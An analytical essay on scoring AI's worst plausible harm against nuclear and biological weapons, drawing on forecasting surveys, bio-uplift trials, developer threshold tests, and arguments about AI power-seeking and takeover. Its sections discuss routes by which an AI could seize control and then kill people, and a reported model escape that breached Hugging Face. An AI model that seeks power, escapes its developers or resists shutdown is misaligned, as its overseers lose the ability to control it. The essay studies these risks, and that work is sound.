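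Brent and McKelvey's test established that the models' instructions were correct, and the laboratory trial suggests that correct instructions are not enough for most beginners. But the trial does not refute Brent and McKelvey, because its volunteers had only eight weeks, whereas a fanatic might persist for years, and an attack needs only one person to succeed.

None of this evidence comes close to B. Most of the world's children have had polio vaccines, and the trial involved a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. Making a known virus falls far short of carrying out the worst biological attack a state could manage.

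### More attackers or a worse attack

AI makes a catastrophe more likely if it helps more people reach B, and makes the worst attack deadlier if it raises B. Most forecasts concern only the likelihood of a catastrophe.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI models had certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. This is a fivefold increase in the probability of an event that scores only 5, and it doesn't show whether AI would make the worst epidemic any worse.

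Researchers at the institute later used the laboratory trial to see how such estimates respond to evidence. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict its results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the central tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, which is a reason for caution when relying on specialists for a biological score.

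After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. "Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. If a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, they would put the chance at 0.7%. The estimated risk rises by a smaller factor than the beginners' success rate, perhaps because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people. The forecasters disagreed widely in the first survey, where a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher.

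*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* treats likelihood and severity separately. In one scenario, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The paper estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, a score a little above 6. The damage is greater in scenarios where AI or other tools also help discover new viruses.

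In principle, AI could make a catastrophe several times more likely without inheriting any of its harm under the rule in the table's last column. In practice, a catastrophe's likelihood and the harm ceiling are hard to separate, because the ceiling depends on the forecaster's plausibility floor. On Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorism, with α at 0.5 and a floor of 1 in 100 per century, the worst plausible attack kills about 100 million people. If AI makes attacks five times as frequent without making weapons deadlier, attacks of every size become roughly five times as likely, and the worst one above the same floor kills 2.5 billion. This raises the ceiling score from 8 to 9.4.

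Multiplying the frequency of attacks by k adds log₁₀(k)/α to the score. The curve behind this formula is too crude to give reliable exact figures, but under any method with a probability floor, more frequent attacks can raise the score even if none becomes deadlier. One way to avoid this is to choose the scenarios before considering AI, then ask only whether AI would make any of them deadlier.

### Tests for novel weapons

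Anthropic's two biological thresholds roughly match the distinction between likelihood and severity. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons, which mainly affects how likely an attack is. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons, which might raise B.

Anthropic has changed how its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the higher threshold. The February 2026 version covered help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The July version covers help with weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and focuses on whether a model can replace scarce experts. COVID-19 scores 7.2, so a model could now cross the threshold without making the worst plausible attack any worse.

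In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Biology experts who developed catastrophic scenarios with it rated its helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it as helpful as a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas and kept returning to the same design. When Anthropic's science fellows tried to design a novel or enhanced agent with its help, their plans were only marginally feasible.

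A different exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task impossible without the AI model. If AI can largely make up for missing expertise in defence, it might do the same for attack.

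Anthropic had already called its June decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. The outside reviewers at MCNAIR point out that the September decision depends mostly on weaknesses people found while testing the model by hand. More skilled users might have got more out of the model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer. In November it placed the newer Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

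A ceiling score should describe the model without safeguards, unless the forecaster thinks a breach is too unlikely to be plausible. Safeguards make misuse less likely, but somebody might get round them or steal the model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos.

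Current evidence suggests that AI probably makes attacks more likely but doesn't yet raise B by much. A forecaster who scores today's AI by the harm that would be out of reach without it should therefore give it a low inherited score. However, the margin for novel weapons looks thin, and tests on 2026 models provide little support for a low score in 2040.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

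Another approach is to start from the worst outcome and ask whether AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who coded the four technologies in RAND's earlier report, did this with an engineer and a mathematician in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They asked whether AI could kill every human if it tried, and set aside whether it would try. They excluded disasters that left survivors, even if civilisation collapsed.

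Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

The team thought that some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

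The team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though a very high death rate alone would not be enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone they infected. The main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off, which an AI would need some other way to reach.

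Warming from carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could, in a quantity smaller than the mass of plastic the world produces each year. An AI would have to organise the effort to make these gases without international monitors stopping it.

To cause extinction by any of these routes, an AI would need to have that goal, control the physical systems involved, and get human help while hiding its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed, because killing the survivors would take further action. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to cause but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He opposed halting AI development because of this risk, since people would lose too many benefits.

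The team's doubts about total extinction barely affect a ceiling score. Killing 99.99% of humanity and killing all of it both score about 9.9, differing by only 0.00004 of a point. A nuclear war scores as high as 9.8 even if it could never kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could cause considerable devastation without ending the species, if people gave it enough access and authority.

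The choice of attribution rule matters far more. If AI is scored on all the harm it enables, any of the three routes could put it near the top of the scale. If it is scored only on harm that would be impossible without it, the nuclear route adds little, because governments can already fire the warheads. Vermeer remarks that humans don't need AI's help to destroy themselves. The greenhouse gas route also adds little, because factories could already make the gases.

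So far, those two routes seem to have lacked an attacker who wants to end humanity. An AI with that goal would be a new kind of attacker, and it might make scenarios plausible that are now too unlikely to count.

### An AI with unlimited time

Critics of the RAND study object that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods. This is a fair objection to any attempt to find a maximum. Examining a few methods can show that the worst possible harm is at least a certain size, but an unexamined method might always cause more.

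Their more important objection is that an AI could take control first and kill people later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI might win control through a similar show of force, with help from propaganda or hired workers. It would then have unlimited time to cause extinction by any means, and could kill the isolated communities that would survive a pandemic.

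One reply is that this objection changes the subject. The RAND team chose to study what particular weapons could do, and control over people does not make a nuclear warhead any deadlier. On this view, even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools. The critics answer that a ruler can order some people to kill others, and that past genocides have needed little technology.

The critics are right that a slow extinction under a permanent ruler would need less destructive power than the sudden one RAND studied. But they assume the AI has already won, which is much of what sceptics dispute. The bombing of Rotterdam led to surrender because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. The comparison leaves open what an AI would use instead of an army.

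A ceiling score covers a single connected episode, so it is also unclear how much of this killing would count. Deaths spread over several centuries might belong to one campaign or to many separate decisions. If they all count, AI reaches 9.9 without inheriting anything from biological weapons, because its power to kill would come from its control over people and it could use almost any weapon.

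## The case for placing AI above, beside or far below nuclear weapons

An AI that had already taken control of people could cause harm at the top of the scale with almost any weapon. People who place AI above nuclear weapons think an AI could plausibly gain that control, and people who place it far below mostly think it couldn't. Those who place the two side by side are often comparing how much priority each should get rather than how many people each could kill.

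If severe nuclear winter is plausible, nuclear weapons score up to 9.8, which leaves little room above them on a scale that ends at about 9.9. Placing AI above them would then mainly mean that humanity could not recover. A nuclear war that killed 6.5 billion people would leave more than 1.5 billion to rebuild, while an AI that had defeated humanity could stop the survivors from rebuilding. If nuclear winter is too unlikely to count, nuclear weapons score 8, and an AI at 9.9 could kill about 80 times as many people.

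### From intelligence to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that AI could overpower humanity. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends mostly on us because our brains are better. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds a reason to expect conflict. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AI that planned well would tend to seek it, a claim philosophers call instrumental convergence. Carlsmith also distinguishes the result from an ordinary accident. Unlike nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up, a power-seeking AI would actively try to spread and could work around each attempt to stop it.

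Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. People will be able to afford AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, make plans, and understand how power works.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use these systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
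4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. The 2021 estimate gave the first four a joint probability of about 14%. This implies that if AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the chance of the last two also holding would be a little under 40%.

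The first four claims mostly affect how likely a catastrophe is. A ceiling score depends on the fifth claim and on an assumption Carlsmith's argument doesn't need, that the AI kills people. To reach 9.9, a forecaster has to assume that an AI in control would plausibly kill nearly everyone, either on purpose or by using up what people need to live.

The argument can also be made without assuming superintelligence, as Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, did in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Like skilled human workers, the copies could earn money, write software and recruit human helpers. But they would have to work together against people, and they would still need a way to turn work done on computers into physical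 force.

The whole case depends on the step from intelligence to power, and Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Human power also comes from culture and technology built up over many generations, and a single uneducated person would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People also design AI systems and decide what to connect them to, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

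Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument for AI catastrophe. An AI might find a little extra power useful without having any reason to disempower humanity. This is a good reason to lower the probability of catastrophe, but it has less effect on the worst harm AI could do. Somebody could deliberately give an AI the goal of taking over, and what it could then achieve doesn't depend on whether AIs tend to seek power on their own.

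### What more capable species did to others

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tries to quantify the gorilla comparison. About half of all megafauna species, large animals such as mammoths, died out shortly after humans arrived. Taken at face value, that rate would give humanity even odds of surviving the arrival of something more capable.

But humans may be unusual among intelligent species. Other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none has driven another species to extinction. He therefore divided the human figures by 8, the number of great ape species, and then by 450, the number of primate species.

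| Share of species lost | Humans only | Average over 8 great apes | Average over 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna, shortly after humans arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, same period | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

Freitas-Groff also looked at invasive species, which bring new abilities into an ecosystem without being especially clever. Each new mammal predator on an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new herbivores had no effect. He combined all the species figures, adjusted for how fast an AI might act, and got an average extinction risk of about 7% over fifty years. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to the few large figures, was about 0.5%.

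The choice of which species to count changes the probability by a factor of several hundred. It can also change the ceiling, because of the plausibility floor. Without a floor, a single case of a more capable species wiping out others would be enough to show that it can happen, however many harmless apes there are. But if a forecaster reads the table as the chance that AI kills everyone, the 6.25% figure is above a floor of 1 in 100, the 0.11% figure is just above a floor of 1 in 1,000, and the 0.04% figure is below both. Someone who counts all the primates could therefore give AI a much lower score than someone who counts only humans.

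The comparison has other problems. The megafauna died out over tens of thousands of years, which is hard to call one episode. People are also large and slow to breed, as many of those animals were, but there are eight billion of us and we might understand what was happening in time to respond. Rats have thrived by living near humans. As a guide to AI, the figures may be too high because people design AI, or too low because an AI could improve itself in ways that no animal can, and Freitas-Groff has no firm view on which.

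Freitas-Groff's study also suggests that scoring AI by the worst harm it could do leaves out the likelier danger, which is AI taking control of resources that humans now hold. Using all his comparisons, including some with companies and governments, he estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of those resources. He put the chance of human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

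### Equal priority or an equal ceiling

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". People often cite it as evidence that experts consider AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

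The signatories agreed to a narrower claim about priority, which depends on a risk's likelihood, how much people are already doing about it and whether more effort would help, as well as on the worst case. Someone could sign while believing that AI is less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a disaster but that its risks are badly neglected. The sentence implies that AI could cause extinction, which is a score of 9.9, but not that nuclear war could. A signatory who thought nuclear winter was a myth, and scored nuclear weapons at 8.6, would have no reason to object to the wording.

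Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed the nuclear comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to deter one another from trying to dominate the world through AI, because rivals would sabotage any such attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

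This is a claim about strategy. The deterrence works only if governments fear that a rival with superior AI could dominate them permanently, which they might fear even if the AI never killed anyone. The three also worry about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but in that case the worst harm is limited to what the weapon could do. Neither argument shows that AI and nuclear weapons could kill the same number of people.

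The case for giving AI and nuclear weapons an equal ceiling is better. A forecaster who accepts both severe nuclear winter and a plausible AI catastrophe with several billion deaths will give the two similar scores, because the scale has little room at the top. Suppose AI scores 9.9 and nuclear weapons score 9.8, every other attribute matches, and each point of difference adds 1 to the distance. The nuclear case then has a similarity weight of about 0.9, close to that of a perfect match. Choosing "above" or "beside" therefore makes little difference to a forecast based on past cases, unless the forecaster adds an attribute for whether survivors could recover. The case for "beside" depends at least as much on accepting the worst nuclear estimates as on anything about AI.

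### AI as a tool that people control

The best-known case for placing AI far below nuclear weapons is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They accept that AI may change society as much as electricity or the internet did, and they call those technologies normal too. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", so they would reject the gorilla comparison.

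Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far it can change the world around it. People today have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age but vastly more power, because of better tools and more knowledge. In their view, AI is another such tool, so as it improves, the people who control it become more powerful. An AI gains power of its own only if people give it power or fail to stop it from taking power. They think ordinary precautions can prevent both, without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies.

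Slow adoption gives people time to take those precautions. After an AI method is invented and turned into a product, organisations can take decades to start using it, especially where mistakes can kill people. A hospital or power company would see a system fail at small tasks before trusting it with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's other protection is resilience, preparing society to limit harm and recover from it so that one failure or attack doesn't become a catastrophe.

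If all this is right, AI's direct ceiling could be close to those of ordinary industrial technologies, perhaps 2 to 4. But Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they were describing the median outcome and had not tried to estimate probabilities. The median outcome can be mild even when the worst case is terrible. For example, nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war in the median year since 1945. A forecaster who infers a low ceiling from the essay must also assume that losing control of AI is too unlikely to count as plausible.

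Slow adoption supports that premise less than it seems to. Caution at hospitals and banks limits the harm that AI can do through them, but it wouldn't slow a terrorist with a stolen model or an AI that had escaped its developer. A few reckless organisations are also enough to give an AI dangerous access, even if most are careful.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in the essay. Three of them bear on the ceiling: that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that people can rely on controlling AI systems without giving them the right goals, and that people can set some risks aside as "speculative". The third matters most for a ceiling score. If nobody can tell whether a scenario has a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-5,000 chance, calling it speculative is accurate, but that doesn't show that the chance is below the floor.

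Critics also respond to the point about tools. They argue that people used their intelligence to invent tools, and that AI systems can now invent and use them too. Defenders can reply that people with good AI tools would also be stronger and could use them against a rogue system. The two sides still disagree about whether AI under human control would be strong enough to counter AI outside it.

Resilience is the part of the case that could directly reduce the worst possible harm. Better disease surveillance and protective equipment would reduce deaths in the worst pandemic as well as in the average one. But somebody has to build these defences. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later defence of the essay, argues that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience now or resort later to harsher and less effective measures,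 such as restricting who has advanced AI. So a forecaster can give AI a lower score for a future with good defences, but shouldn't give it that score today.

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their current position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in one of their tests expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society.

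That position fits a low probability of disaster better than a low limit on how much harm a disaster could do. The 2025 essay dismissed scenarios in which AI improves itself very rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues now want early warnings of AI automating its own research, which suggests they think it is likely enough to matter. They don't estimate how many people AI could kill, so forecasters shouldn't infer a number from their work.

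### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, accepts a nuclear comparison but criticises the 2023 statement for encouraging people to think of AI as a sudden, all-or-nothing catastrophe. It argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, because AI disrupts systems that depend on one another, and the effects are complex and uncertain. Its examples are disinformation that makes people distrustful, social media algorithms that divide them, and fake media that damage democratic debate.

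Nuclear weapons score above 9 only because of the famine that nuclear winter would cause. If AI could disrupt the world as badly as nuclear winter, it would score higher than the nuclear explosions themselves, even though none of the examples involves mass death.

The comparison covers how harm spreads but doesn't estimate how much there would be. To justify a high score, someone would have to describe how distrust and polarisation lead to hundreds of millions of deaths, as the nuclear scientists did for soot and crops. The deaths might come from a breakdown of food supply or medical care. Disinformation could also make a war more likely, though under the rules for derived harm, most of the deaths in that war would be counted towards the weapons' score.

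### The forecasting tournament

The largest panel comparison of AI risks with nuclear and biological risks comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their answers.

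Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, a score of about 8.9. Extinction means fewer than 5,000 people survive. The last column divides the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate, as a rough guide to how often each group expects a catastrophe to end in extinction.

| Risk and group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
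|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Natural and engineered diseases, according to superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |

These figures are all probabilities, but because the tournament asked about two sizes of disaster, they also give some information about the worst harm each technology could do. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. They seem to think that an AI catastrophe, if it happened, would be more likely than a nuclear one to kill everyone.

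Whether this puts AI above nuclear weapons again depends on the floor. With a floor of 1 in 100 by 2100, a catastrophe is plausible for all three risks based on the superforecasters' medians, but extinction is plausible for none. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, extinction becomes plausible for AI alone, so AI scores 9.9. Nuclear weapons might still score 9.8, because nobody asked about disasters that would kill more than a tenth of humanity but not all of it. Based on the AI experts' median, human extinction from AI is plausible with either floor.

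Several of the written reasons concerned the worst harm AI could do. Doubters said that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little by hunting down the millions of people who live in remote places. That is a fair objection to the claim that AI could cause extinction, but sparing a few million people would hardly change the score. Others pointed to the many possible methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might only have to succeed once.

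The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. These conditional figures are better for a ceiling score, which measures how much harm advanced AI could do once it exists.

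The participants also did not set priorities by probability alone. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, including the superforecasters who thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely. Many participants could have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.

The institute followed up on the tournament with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for weeks. They ended almost as far apart as they began. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A 2025 review of the tournament's early forecasts found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI's progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance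 of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems managed it that July. This is a reason to distrust 2022 forecasts that dangerous AI was unlikely to arrive soon, but it is little evidence of how many people such an AI could kill.

### RAND's assessment and the MIT study

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covers AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroids and comets, and supervolcanoes. It comes closest to what a forecaster scoring the worst possible harm would want, because it assesses each risk's likelihood and potential consequences separately, but it gives estimates only "where feasible". Its AI chapter discusses nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage as ways in which AI could cause harm, as well as the disempowerment of humanity. AI's consequences therefore overlap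 with those of other risks in the assessment, and anyone comparing them has to decide which deaths to count under both AI and another risk.

The newest of these panels produced much more alarming numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks, and each expert rated the ones they knew about.

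For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, based on how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. MIT FutureTech published definitions of the levels with the results, and these convert fairly easily to ceiling scores. The two lowest levels involve no deaths. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 deaths, a score of 0 to 2. "Severe" goes up to a million deaths, a score of 6, and "catastrophic" covers everything above that, including a threat to humanity's existence.

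On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, assuming governments and companies carried on as they were. They put it at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks both fell to 12%.

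These are also probabilities, and they provide almost no information about the ceiling. The top level covers scores from 6 to 9.9, which is most of the range people disagree about. An expert who thought AI could kill at most two million people might assign the same points as one who thought it could kill everyone.

An outcome could also count as catastrophic without killing anybody, through financial losses above $100 billion or harms such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts were told to use whichever kind of harm was most severe. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people but would qualify because of its cost. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which is more than the experts said. The 12.8% chance they gave to a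 catastrophe from false information is easier to understand as a forecast of political or economic damage than of a million deaths.

The different thresholds also explain much of the gap between this study and the tournament, where AI experts gave a median 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and superforecasters gave 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues point out that their definition was far more lenient. It required a million deaths or a large enough financial loss, while the tournament's required about 800 million deaths.

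### Escapes from containment

According to Axios, which covered the MIT study in July 2026, news had broken a week earlier that an OpenAI model had escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That year's disclosures gave forecasters evidence they had mostly lacked, from real systems that had got past the limits their developers set.

The breach should raise most people's estimate of how likely a loss of control is. It makes Carlsmith's fourth claim easier to believe, although it did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and it counts against the view that ordinary precautions will be enough to keep AI under control. But breaking into a company's computers is very different from killing people, and the breach doesn't show how much harm an AI could do with more time, more copies or access to weapons. Evidence about the worst harm AI could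 do would have to come from elsewhere, such as tests of whether an escaped model could keep running while its developer tried to shut it down, or could obtain laboratory equipment and people to operate it.

Even so, incidents like this can move a ceiling score abruptly. A forecaster with a floor of 1 in 1,000 might think AI has a 1-in-1,500 chance of killing everyone and can otherwise kill at most a million people. AI then scores 6. If the forecaster raises that chance to 1 in 900 because of the breach, the score jumps to 9.9, although the estimated probability has less than doubled and nobody has learned anything new about how an AI would kill people.

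## Whether scoring AI's ceiling assumes the answer

If a forecaster raises AI's ceiling score because extinction has come to seem more likely, and then uses that score to estimate the chance of extinction, the reasoning seems to go in a circle. The charge has four steps:

1. To score AI, a forecaster must judge whether AI could plausibly cause mass death.
2. The forecast should inform that judgement.
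3. An input that depends on the output adds no evidence for it.
4. So a base rate calculated from the score adds no evidence either.

These steps are a reconstruction. The closest published objections are about how forecasters choose reference classes and whether anyone can put a probability on AI catastrophe. None of them mentions ceiling scores.

### Disputes over the reference class

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained of "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking the inside view means forecasting from the details of the case itself. People can choose different classes of similar cases, and whatever happens, somebody can say afterwards that it resembled their class. In Yudkowsky's example, one blogger classed the prediction that AI will transform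 the world with beliefs in a coming new age, and said such beliefs had always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with four past jumps in the pace of growth, from the first animal brains to industry, and calculated that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky would have chosen the origin of life and the arrival of human design, after which nothing went on as before.

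Yudkowsky accepts the outside view when the cases are alike. For example, Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before a deadline finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. A new essay is about as similar to the earlier ones as they are to one another, but a self-improving AI does not resemble the invention of farming that closely.

A commenter on the essay came closest to calling this circular, complaining that people search selectively for a reference class that supports "a foregone conclusion" and then present the result as the outside view. A ceiling score makes this easier to do without noticing. Someone who gives AI a 9.9 has chosen nuclear weapons over the internet as the main comparison, but the number makes that choice look like a measurement.

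More elaborate methods have met the same objection. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and running a multiple regression on their characteristics, much like coding technologies on shared attributes. Another replied that if the reference class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'". *Taboo “Outside View”* argues that people wrongly extend the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to looser methods, such as averaging several estimates with intuitive weights. Similarity weights follow an explicit formula, but someone still has to judge how much each attribute matters.

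Narayanan and Kapoor go further in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that no subject has one correct reference class and that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers the insurer uses. Political events are harder to classify. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is even less like any past event. In their view, animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

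Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. Some reference classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their results suggests a reasonable range, and readers can see which class a high or low number depends on. Hanson made a similar reply to Yudkowsky, saying that forecasters should openly compare their abstractions, including how well each has worked before. These are good reasons to publish results for several ceiling scores, but they don't show that any particular score is right.

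### Circular definitions, double counting and hindsight

"Circular" can refer to several mistakes, and they have different remedies.

A definition can be circular. Suppose someone gives AI a 9.9 because they think the chance of extinction is above a floor of 1 in 1,000. They use the 9.9 to select comparable technologies, and conclude from those that the chance is above 1 in 1,000. They already assumed this conclusion when they chose the score, so the comparison adds no evidence for it.

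Double counting is easier to miss. Suppose a forecaster doubles the odds of an AI catastrophe, from 1:20 to 1:10, because of Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking. They also raise AI's ceiling score because of that argument, and then double the odds again, to 1:5, because of the new base rate. If they had no other reason for the higher score, they have counted one argument twice, and the odds should have stayed at 1:10. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down their reasons for the score and not using them again when they adjust the base rate.

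Hindsight affects the scores of past technologies. Suppose ten technologies looked capable of killing a million people when they were new, and one eventually did. The rate of catastrophe among them is 10%. If a researcher who knows the outcomes then gives eight of the harmless ones low scores, only two high-scoring technologies remain, and the rate among those is 50%. Nobody knows yet how AI will turn out, so it belongs with the original ten, and the 50% figure is much too high for it.

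### How much of the charge survives

The first step treats a ceiling score as an implicit probability, which is only partly true, because an event can score very high and still be very unlikely. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across scores about 9.9 because it could kill nearly everyone, but Freitas-Groff cites an estimate that the chance of such an impact is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average year.

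However, the asteroid scores 9.9 only if the forecaster's floor is low enough. Its chance is about 1 in 15,000 per century, so a forecaster with a floor of 1 in 1,000 would have to leave it out. With that floor, AI could score 9.9 whether its chance of causing extinction is 0.2% or 50%. Past cases might help to decide between those figures, but they can't help to show that the chance exceeds 0.1%, because the forecaster has already assumed that.

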